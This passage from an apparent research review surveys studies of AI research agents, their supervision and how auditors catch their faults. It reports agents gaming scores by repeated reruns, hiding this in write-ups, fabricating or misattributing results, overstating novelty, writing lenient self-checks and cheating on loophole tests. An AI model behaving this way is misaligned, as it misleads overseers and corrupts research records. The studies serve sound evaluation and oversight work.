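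Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a scaffold, most of them three times. The mean score was 50.91 with full instructions, 29.10 with only the method and 26.62 with only the goal. Adding irrelevant information to the goal-only instructions hardly changed the mean, which was 26.99. The scores give partial credit, so 50.91 does not mean that about half the results were correct.

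Most of the loss came from removing the detailed procedure. Telling the agents the method added only 2.5 points over giving them only the goal, and the strongest configuration did slightly better without the method. The method-only version used 59% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than the full instructions, and the goal-only version used 25% more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a method without a procedure restricts the agent to one approach but still leaves it to reconstruct the details.

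A hint probably helps more when an agent lacks only one piece, which may explain why this result differs from that of the cosmology project. There, a brief mention of anisotropic damping put Nguyen's agent on the right track after weeks of failure, but the agent already had a nearly complete program and the source code of another one that worked. The agents in ASI-Bench had to build everything from the start.

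The table compares the effect of instructions with the differences between configurations.

| Scaffold and model | Full instructions | Method only | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" reasoning setting | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (one run) | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.85 | 26.49 | 24.84 |
| Claude Code, MiMo V2.5 Pro | 41.70 | 18.49 | 16.49 |
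| MiMo Code, MiMo V2.5 Pro | 27.73 | 11.33 | 11.50 |
| Mean of all 18 configurations | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 |

Every configuration scored at least 14 points lower with only the goal than with full instructions, and the average drop was 24.3 points. The gap between the best and worst configurations was larger, at 40.1 points with only the goal, but it includes differences between scaffolds. For example, MiMo V2.5 Pro scored five points higher on the goal-only tasks in Claude Code than in MiMo Code.

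Ten of the configurations used Claude Code, so their models can be compared within the same scaffold. When given only the goal, the weakest of these models scored 16.49 and the strongest 40.70, a gap of 24.2 points. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest therefore helped about as much as giving an average configuration full instructions. The match is partly a coincidence, since adding a weaker model to the test would have widened the gap, but the two effects are of similar size.

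GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.60 with only the goal, almost exactly what DeepSeek V4 Flash scored with full instructions. On this benchmark, a stronger model and fuller instructions could therefore substitute for each other. Neither was enough for a high score, and even strong models with full instructions scored below 73.

ASI-Bench tested guidance without oversight, since nobody watched the agents, questioned their results or decided which ones to accept. The two can vary separately, so an agent might follow excellent instructions with no oversight, or receive only a goal and have an expert check everything it produces. In the formula from earlier, instructions raise *p*, the chance that a result is right before anyone checks it. The experiment does not measure *d*, the chance that a supervisor catches a wrong result, so it cannot give an error rate among accepted results.

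The full instructions also contain more than most supervisors could offer, because whoever wrote them had to know a method that works, down to the numerical details. In new research, finding that method is often much of the job. Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that agents still depend heavily on people, but it equally reflects how much of each task people had already done by writing the instructions.

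### Changing who the supervisor is

AutoResearchClaw's script changed the timing of supervision but kept the same supervisor, while *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the timing roughly the same and changed the supervisor. It adapted 200 tasks from five benchmarks, including 40 from ASI-Bench, so that an agent had to work with a simulated researcher. On most of the tasks, this researcher approved the agent's plan and then reviewed its results. A language model played the researcher, either with no particular character or with one of four detailed profiles, such as an engineer who likes concrete explanations or a curriculum designer who prefers to be brief.

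The profiles made only a modest difference to the scores. For 20 of the 23 model configurations, the average score with the four profiles was within three points of the score with no profile. The exceptions included GPT-5 mini, which gained 5.3 points, and GPT-5.5, which lost 5.9. Scores varied much more between models, from 14.56 for GPT-5 nano to 51.00 for Claude Fable 5.1 when the researcher had no profile.

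The experiment was not designed to test whether capability matters more than the supervisor. It varied the simulated researcher's background and manner, but every profile had the same facts about the task. Every run also included a researcher. The same model played both the agent and the researcher, so a weak agent also had a weak supervisor, and part of the gap between models may come from the supervision.

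With GPT-6 Astra in both roles, the engineer profile had the highest average score. Its largest gain was in physics and engineering tasks, where an engineer's knowledge should help. It scored 76.91 on those tasks, compared with 66.73 for no profile. But the margins of error overlap, and the engineer profile also called for detailed communication, so expertise may have had little to do with the result.

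The profiles did change the conversation. Agents wrote more when the researcher preferred detail, and in some cases asked more follow-up questions. On one set of tasks, the simulated researcher had facts that the agent needed. In failed runs, agents working with the four profiles obtained all of those facts between 20% and 42% of the time, while agents working with no profile never did. The supervisor's manner may therefore affect how much an agent finds out, even when it does not change the final score.

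### An earlier experiment with real people

Few experiments in this area use live participants, and the main example tested an earlier generation of AI. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team tried to reproduce the numerical results of a published social science paper. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some were told to let it lead with only minimal guidance.

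The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results at about the same rate, and both did much better than the AI-led teams. Both were also better than the AI-led teams at proposing and carrying out robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds under reasonable changes to the analysis. The human-only teams found the most major errors, followed by the AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more per team than the AI-led teams.

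This experiment is stronger evidence about human involvement than the tests with scripts or simulated researchers, because random assignment makes differences in skill between the groups unlikely to explain the results. Teams did better when people did more than minimally guide the AI, which is some support for supervision. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that a person and an AI together will outperform a person alone. Adding an assistant did not raise the success rate, and teams with an assistant found fewer errors.

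The published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), reports a 37% reproduction rate for the AI-led approach. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the approach could still be useful where nobody has the time or money to check papers by hand. The figure is weak evidence about current agents, which can run code and work for hours without help. The teams were also checking other people's finished work, which differs from supervising new research.

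*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a smaller randomised study, has a design closer to current practice. Five evaluators reproduced results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, with and without a Codex agent running GPT-5.4. All five had a master's degree in data science and experience of this kind of work, and they used the same prompt template for every paper when working with the agent. They also co-wrote the study, so they knew its purpose. Because it compares a person alone with a person using an agent, the study can measure how much the agent adds to a person's work, but not how much human involvement adds to the work of an agent.

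## Tests that compare models, with little or no supervision

In another group of tests, researchers give agents a research task, mostly leave them alone and grade the results. Several of these tests run many models on the same tasks, which makes them the best evidence on what capability contributes. In the earlier formula, they estimate *p*, the chance that a result is right before anyone checks it. They rarely vary the supervision, so they can show that one model does better than another when working mostly alone, but not whether a good supervisor would have eliminated the difference.

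### Two questions with unpublished answers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and its authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the answer or remember it from training. The graders have already spent months on the question.

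Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The other was about neural networks that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These networks become less accurate, without warning, when new data stop resembling the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change in harmless ways.

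Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, a separate budget for graphics processors and full access to the web. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. People intervened three times, to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable draft. These interventions gave the agents no research ideas, but they mean that the runs were not fully autonomous.

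The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Before the runs, nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The papers still failed, with the personality paper scoring 2 ("Reject") and the alarm paper 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. In the alarm project, the agent tried several signals from inside the network, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal exists. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also built an alarm that uses only the network's predictions. This alarm beat two earlier methods on artificial data, but on real data its detection score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would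 score 0.5.

As far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell, the agents reported their experiments honestly. When a fair comparison with a rival method overturned the personality paper's main claim, the agent dropped it. The researchers found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, had caught all five. So a reader could probably have trusted the numbers in these papers, but not the conclusion of the alarm paper.

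The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon automate its own development, and that this could have influenced the study. The papers' grades, 1 and 2, were so low that only a large bias could have kept either from being accepted. The bigger limitation is that there were only two papers.

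### Which failures a supervisor could have repaired

Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five failures. The easiest to fix was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its credit for the strongest AI reviewing tool. A script can count pages and block a submission until the agent has ordered a review, so neither check needs an expert.

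The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper. When the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, they added a loop that sent the agent back to work, with a new review, whenever it stopped early. This agent instead used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. A spending plan with a limit for each stage might have fixed that too, although the agents in the first two runs had a plan for their time and ignored it.

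A third failure was that the agents did not backtrack far enough. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither went back to the start. The agent in the alarm project rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. It then went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in "Weak Reject". An escalation trigger like the one Nguyen recommended after the cosmology project would have brought in a person after a few such rounds.

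That person might not have needed a new idea. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents had rejected these hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets, so a supervisor could have told the agents to retest them on more data. In the personality project, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours.

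The agents also misjudged what counts as good enough for a leading conference. Their AI reviewers had raised many of the faults that the experts later found. One had pointed out that six failed signals do not show that no signal can work. But the agents gave these complaints about the same weight as the many minor ones around them. In their final reports, both agents also cited praise from the most lenient reviewing tool. An expert could have picked out the two or three fatal complaints without doing any of the research, which seems an efficient use of expertise.

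The last failure would be the hardest for a supervisor to repair. When reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, whereas a good researcher would have found a stronger test or reframed the question. A supervisor who supplied the new test or framing would be doing the central part of the research, so a good paper would be little evidence that the agent can be trusted with that work.

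Nobody reran the projects with a supervisor, so all of this is a guess about what would have helped. Kirgis and colleagues also disagree among themselves about the underlying cause. A fresh start might have been enough if the agents had stuck to an early conclusion, but it would probably have led to another weak paper if they lacked creativity.

Two smaller findings concern whether better software could do the supervisor's job. The researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. The agents' built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Both papers were bad, so the test cannot show whether the reviewer recognises bad papers or rejects everything.

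The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same failures and again ended in a negative result without a new contribution. One clear improvement was that the agent found and used a real dataset that had changed over time. The repeat changed both the model and the scaffold, so either could explain the improvement. The trial runs give slightly cleaner evidence on capability. With its reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote so badly that the researchers did not send its papers to the experts.

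### Inventing a training method

Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, those in a test by the research group Epoch AI had a score to beat. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how they tried to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The training data for the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did not include that method. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

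On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved 15%. The gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made both results look better than they were. When the agents could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Their logs show that both knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention them at all. Both agents also overstated how novel their methods were.

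Sol behaved differently in the shadow evaluation, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The tasks and software differed, so there could be several reasons. One is that Epoch gave Sol a number to raise, which made specification gaming possible. Whatever the reason, a laboratory should not assume that a model that was honest on one project will be honest on the next.

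Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research. A simple protocol would replace much of that checking for the reruns. The laboratory could fix the number of training runs in advance, or train the final method several times itself and ignore the agent's scores. The false claims of novelty are harder to spot, because the checker has to know the earlier methods.

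Epoch also tested whether agents do better when they already know the central idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score of any agent by rebuilding part of that method, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 tried too, but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the original paper. A supervisor who supplies the central idea may therefore still have to help carry it out. This fits ASI-Bench's finding that strong models scored well below perfect even with full instructions.

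A stronger model can find better ideas and also bend the rules more. The LessWrong forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares how fast models can get a small image classifier to train. Fable introduced a new idea, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule. As the title suggests, Fable also did more specification gaming, or bending the rules of the task, than the other models.

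### Fifteen open problems from scientists

Most tests so far concern machine learning, where researchers build the agents and know the tasks well. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of science. Ten scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up problems to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. About half of the problems have no score to maximise. One of these is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

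For each problem, the scientist set out the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The agents saw all the conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times so they could improve their work. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

To pass, a submission had to be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist. None passed all three tests, and 114 failed the honesty test. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. The table shows how much the results depended on the model.

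| Model | Scaffold | Integrity conditions met | Submissions meeting every integrity condition, out of 15 | Scientists' other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Agent SDK | 65.3% | 0 | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Agent SDK | 59.5% | 0 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Agent SDK | 66.5% | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Agent SDK | 90.4% | 4 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex SDK | 88.7% | 6 | 74.9% |
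| GPT-6 Astra | Codex SDK | 97.8% | 11 | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | 64.7% | 0 | 51.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Agent SDK | 57.4% | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | Software Agent SDK | 54.4% | 0 | 44.3% |

The nine rows differ in both model and scaffold, but four of the agents used the same scaffold. Among these four, the three older Claude models met 60% to 67% of the integrity conditions and Opus 5.5 met 90%, a large improvement in honesty without a new scaffold or a supervisor.

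Failing a single condition meant failing the whole test. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the integrity conditions, the same six agents still had no submission that passed, so the strict standard alone does not explain their zeros. It matters more for completeness. In all, 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. A laboratory could catch many of these gaps with an automatic checklist, but it would have more trouble with the 83 submissions that missed the scientific targets.

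GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and was also the highest-scoring contestant. Lee and colleagues compared its grading with the scientists' opinions of some of the papers, and the two agreed on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. However, those papers came from Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison cannot show whether Astra favours its own work. In addition, the scientists answered questions about goals, weaknesses and quality, not about whether a paper matched its logs. Favouritism could explain part of Astra's lead, but not why Astra scored one Claude model so much higher than the other three.

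Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out why the agents failed. In 58 of them, an agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list from the same program, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. As in the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, the work and its test shared an error. A person with the original plan could have found this one by counting the runs.

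In 34 of the 64 runs, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall in the paper instead of continuing to work, although it had no deadline. This is sometimes the right decision, since a scientist may fail to reach a target and should say so. For any given agent, longer runs were no more likely to meet the scientists' conditions than shorter ones.

### Different models in the same scaffold

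The cleanest comparison of models comes from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built a system called Albert and changed only its language model. One agent proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment on simulated instruments.

Albert explored five virtual worlds, based on subjects such as chemistry and ecology. Each had about five hidden rules that differed from Earth's, so that a model could not succeed by recalling textbook knowledge. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules it found in its best run.

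Newer models found more rules, but no model was best at everything. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. A laboratory that wants to rely on a better model therefore has to know which one is better in its own subject.

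This is good evidence that capability affects discovery, but it is little evidence about whether the models can be trusted. The score does not penalise false rules, so a model that finds three rules and reports two false ones scores the same as a model that reports only the three. Someone who accepted every reported rule would be wrong 40% of the time with the first model and never with the second. Counting only the best of three runs also hides how often a model fails.

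A second test kept the task the same and changed the scaffold. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best simulated alloy it could, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered its score. In the basic version, the agent used the instruments directly. Other versions let it write code, remember useful strategies from earlier runs, or both. Rowstron and Chadha ran each version 50 times with each of four models and found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from the extra tools.

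The effect of the tools depended on the model. GPT-5.4 mostly wrote small scripts and used about 35 experiments per run when it could write code. Gemini 3.1 wrote large optimisation programs and used about 159. Gemini found better materials on average, but it needed many more experiments to do so and often ran into time limits. So the effect of a scaffold measured with one model may not hold for another, and the same could easily be true of a supervision protocol.

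The ARIA runs had no supervisor, but people still had to limit what the agents could read. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of running new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha do not consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they cut off access because an agent that reads an earlier answer has not discovered it.

### How often different models cheat

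Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. Its public tracker showed large differences between models in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

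If cheating were the only source of error and the supervisor accepted all honest work, a supervisor of Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to catch 99.5% of the cheating to match the error rate of GPT-6.2 Astra with no supervisor. This is the strongest evidence in this group that the choice of model can matter more than supervision, at least for this kind of error.

These rates do not carry over directly to research, because the scenarios test agents where loopholes exist. They also vary by test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench at 11%, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest at 39%, and Grok cheated 78% of the time.

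Supervision can also reduce cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help, though the article gives no figures. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, limiting what agents could do cut rule-breaking by about two thirds in one scaffold. Differences between models can be larger, since the highest rate on Gray Swan's tracker is nearly 80 times the lowest. But the leading models are much closer together, at 0.8% and 4.1% for example, so for a laboratory choosing between them, a good protocol might matter as much as the choice of model.

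### Where the checks were already good

Mathematics comes close to a natural experiment in which supervision stays the same while models improve. Formal proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step of a proof, have existed for decades, and Lean, one of the best known, dates from 2013. For years, AI models weren't capable enough to produce many important new theorems for them to check.

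On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in the same area. A version of the proof in Lean was ready the next day. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with the Lean version.

This theorem is due to model capability rather than a better checker. As expected with formal proofs, though, the gain is in how much models can prove, since Lean checks every model's work the same way.

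Greater model capability also improved the supervision itself by making the check easier to use. Translating a major proof into a form that a computer can verify has often taken experts months or years, and most mathematicians have not bothered. If a model can do it in a day, far more results can go through the strongest kind of check in Ding and colleagues' ranking.

People still guide some of this work. In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4. A computer checked the main theorems, so a reader does not have to trust Pagano or the agents to accept them. Nobody has reported a run without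 Pagano's guidance, so it is unclear how much the agents needed it.

Software with a precisely defined purpose can have checks almost as good as these. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, and their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

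Carlini could leave most of the checking to automatic tests because programmers had already written large collections of C programs with known results. Each program tests the compiler in a different way, so an agent could not pass them all by adjusting a number, the way Nguyen's agent did. Carlini could also compare the new compiler with an established one, GCC. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If the system then failed, the fault was probably in the files the new compiler had compiled.

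The supervision here went mostly into designing the tests. Carlini warned that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agent will solve the wrong problem. The model also mattered. Carlini reports that Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile large real programs, and that Opus 4.6 produced one that could.

Nguyen borrowed this approach for the cosmology project, where it worked less well. A compiler that handles every program correctly has served its main purpose, whatever its code looks like inside. A scientific program also has to get its answers for the right reason, and Nguyen's tests compared only a limited set of curves. Even for the compiler, the tests covered only part of what users want. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC with all optimizations turned off.

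## Studies of how well reviewers catch an agent's errors

A proof checker or a large test suite can catch errors without anyone reading the work closely. In most research, a reviewer (a person, an AI system or both) has to notice them. Researchers measure how often reviewers do so by giving them work with known faults, some of them planted, and counting how many they find. The share found estimates *d* in the earlier formula, the chance that supervisors catch a wrong result. Researchers also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every fault.

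### Faults that do not show in the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking flattering measures of success, and running many experiments but reporting the one with the best test score. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model would have seen the answers in training.

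The evidence was clearest for selective reporting. The researchers gave each system sets of five finished experiments, ranked by their results on the data used to build and tune the model. They reversed the test scores so that the worst-ranked experiment had the best one. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst-ranked experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score makes a method look better than it is, because one of many attempts will usually score well by luck.

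Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a small subset or with data they had generated themselves, and some of the papers did not mention it. These substitutions help explain the impossibly high accuracies that The AI Scientist-v2 reported on noisy data. Neither system trained on the test data.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much access to logs and code helps an auditor detect faults in a project. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and planted the fault when there were too few natural examples. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

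| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged faulty and sound projects almost equally often. Half of all the projects had the fault, as did 49% of those it passed, so its approval was very weak evidence that a project was sound. When it had the logs and code, only 24% of the projects it passed had the fault. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from what the auditor could see. Even with this access, about a quarter of the projects accepted by a laboratory that relied on the auditor would have the fault, and the laboratory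 would reject 30% of its sound work.

The auditor also had an advantage most reviewers lack, because its instructions named the fault to look for and listed the signs. But it was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. The study did not test human reviewers.

### Rerunning the code and reading it

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, studied faults that agents had produced on their own. They collected 188 projects from AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on published machine learning methods, and could audit 96 of them. Most of the others lacked data or trained models. Three Claude models flagged possible faults, which three of the researchers checked by hand. In 28 of the 96 projects, the code did not match the report. The most common problems were a method that differed from its description (10 projects) and leaked test data or answers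 (7 projects).

Rerunning the code did not expose all of these faults. The reported numbers were reproduced in 33 projects, but in eight of them the code did not match the claims, so someone who accepted every reproduced result would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. As with the tuned value in Nguyen's cosmology code, the numbers were correct but did not come from the stated method.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether three automatic auditors, all running GPT-5.4, could spot the mismatches by reading the code. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates in their paper.

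| Auditor | Faulty projects flagged, out of 28 | Other projects flagged, out of 68 | Faulty projects among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 | 0 of 2 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 9 of 30 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 5 of 57 |

The first auditor caught every faulty project by flagging nearly everything, though its designers had built it for a somewhat different job. Codex caught two thirds of the faulty projects, but 30% of the projects it passed were faulty. Since 29% of the whole set was faulty, a laboratory would have done just as well by accepting projects at random. ReAgent, built by Shen and colleagues, lists the claims in a report and then looks for the code behind each one. Only 9% of the projects it passed were faulty.

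The model was the same, so the difference must come from the procedure around it. This is good evidence that the design of a check matters, although the same team built both the winning auditor and the test.

Checks on individual numbers have a similar weakness. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, the test with 15 open problems from scientists. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only looks for the same number somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. AutoResearchClaw's number check could make the same mistake unless it also ties each number to its experiment.

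Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on its possible sources. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A pass is therefore useful evidence that a number is traceable, but a failure only means that a person should check it. An AI verifier given the same evidence confirmed more of the correctly attributed numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

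In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers checked an automated research system's papers against the code, logs and raw outputs. They flagged faults in experimental design most often (22.7%) and fabricated results less often (7.4%). The paper concludes that this kind of review reliably catches the most serious faults. However, these figures count only the faults that reviewers found, so they don't measure what share of all faults the reviewers caught.

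### Human reviewers with an AI auditor

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured that share in *DiscoveryAgent*. They planted 36 errors in a paper about an agent's project, leaving out errors that were very easy or nearly impossible to find. Only eight machine learning researchers took part, and each had an hour to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the full log of the project and an "audit agent", which answers questions about the log and points to the evidence.

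The four reviewers without the audit agent found one planted error in total, an average of 0.25 each. Reviewers with the agent found an average of 3.5. Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement, but the reviewers with the agent still missed about 90% of the errors.

The second group had both AI help and a fuller record, so the study can't separate their effects. The comparison may also understate how well reviewers do in practice, because an hour is very little time to read the code of a long project, and many reviewers now use AI tools. Still, a laboratory should not assume that an expert will find most of the errors in an agent's paper in an hour.

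AI auditors did much better in a separate test by the same researchers. Each auditor received 50 claims from an agent's report, half of them altered to make the results look better. With the agent's full log, GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, scored 0.965 on a measure that reaches 1 only when the auditor finds every altered claim and raises no false alarms. With the report alone, it scored just 0.268.

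The people had to find errors in a whole paper, while the AI auditors had a list of claims to check, so the scores do not show that AI auditors are better than people. But the scores do suggest that a protocol could improve review with little extra effort by requiring someone to list every claim in a paper and check each one against the records, much as ReAgent does.

The way a system organised its records also affected how well auditors did. Queen and colleagues' system, DiscoveryAgent, saves each step with its question, result and code. Two weaker models audited these records almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. All three did worse on the records of two other systems, and the weaker models fell further behind. In one case, a report gave the share of the data with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found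 pointed to another file for the true figure. The systems' reports contained different claims, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Good records can therefore partly make up for a weaker auditor, which is one of the few direct findings on whether a better protocol can substitute for a better model.

The planted errors in both tests were mismatches between a report and the work behind it. An audit that checks only for such mismatches would pass an accurate report of a bad analysis. In a genetics project, for example, DiscoveryAgent treated genes as related if their names began with the same letters, such as "CD". An audit later found this problem, but recognising it takes some knowledge of biology.

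Auditors also make mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that the description of the task substantially affected how often an AI auditor flagged scientific code. A laboratory that rewrites its auditor's instructions should therefore measure the auditor's error rates again.

One way to catch false alarms is to let authors reply. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes how authors at the MLSys 2026 conference fixed or explained problems that an agent had found, and the agent then checked their responses. This may work less well for papers written by agents, since there may be no person who knows the work well enough to reply. The paper also mentions tests in which agents that lacked the materials to reproduce a result sometimes returned the number from the original paper, which could make a failed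 reproduction look like a success.

### Peer review by people and by AI

Conference reviewers usually judge the paper, the condition in which AI auditors did worst. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues describe how the conference tested its consistency in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

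Two reviewers can agree that a paper is correct and disagree about its importance, so inconsistent reviews don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed errors. But inconsistency makes acceptance partly a matter of luck, and a developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the ones accepted.

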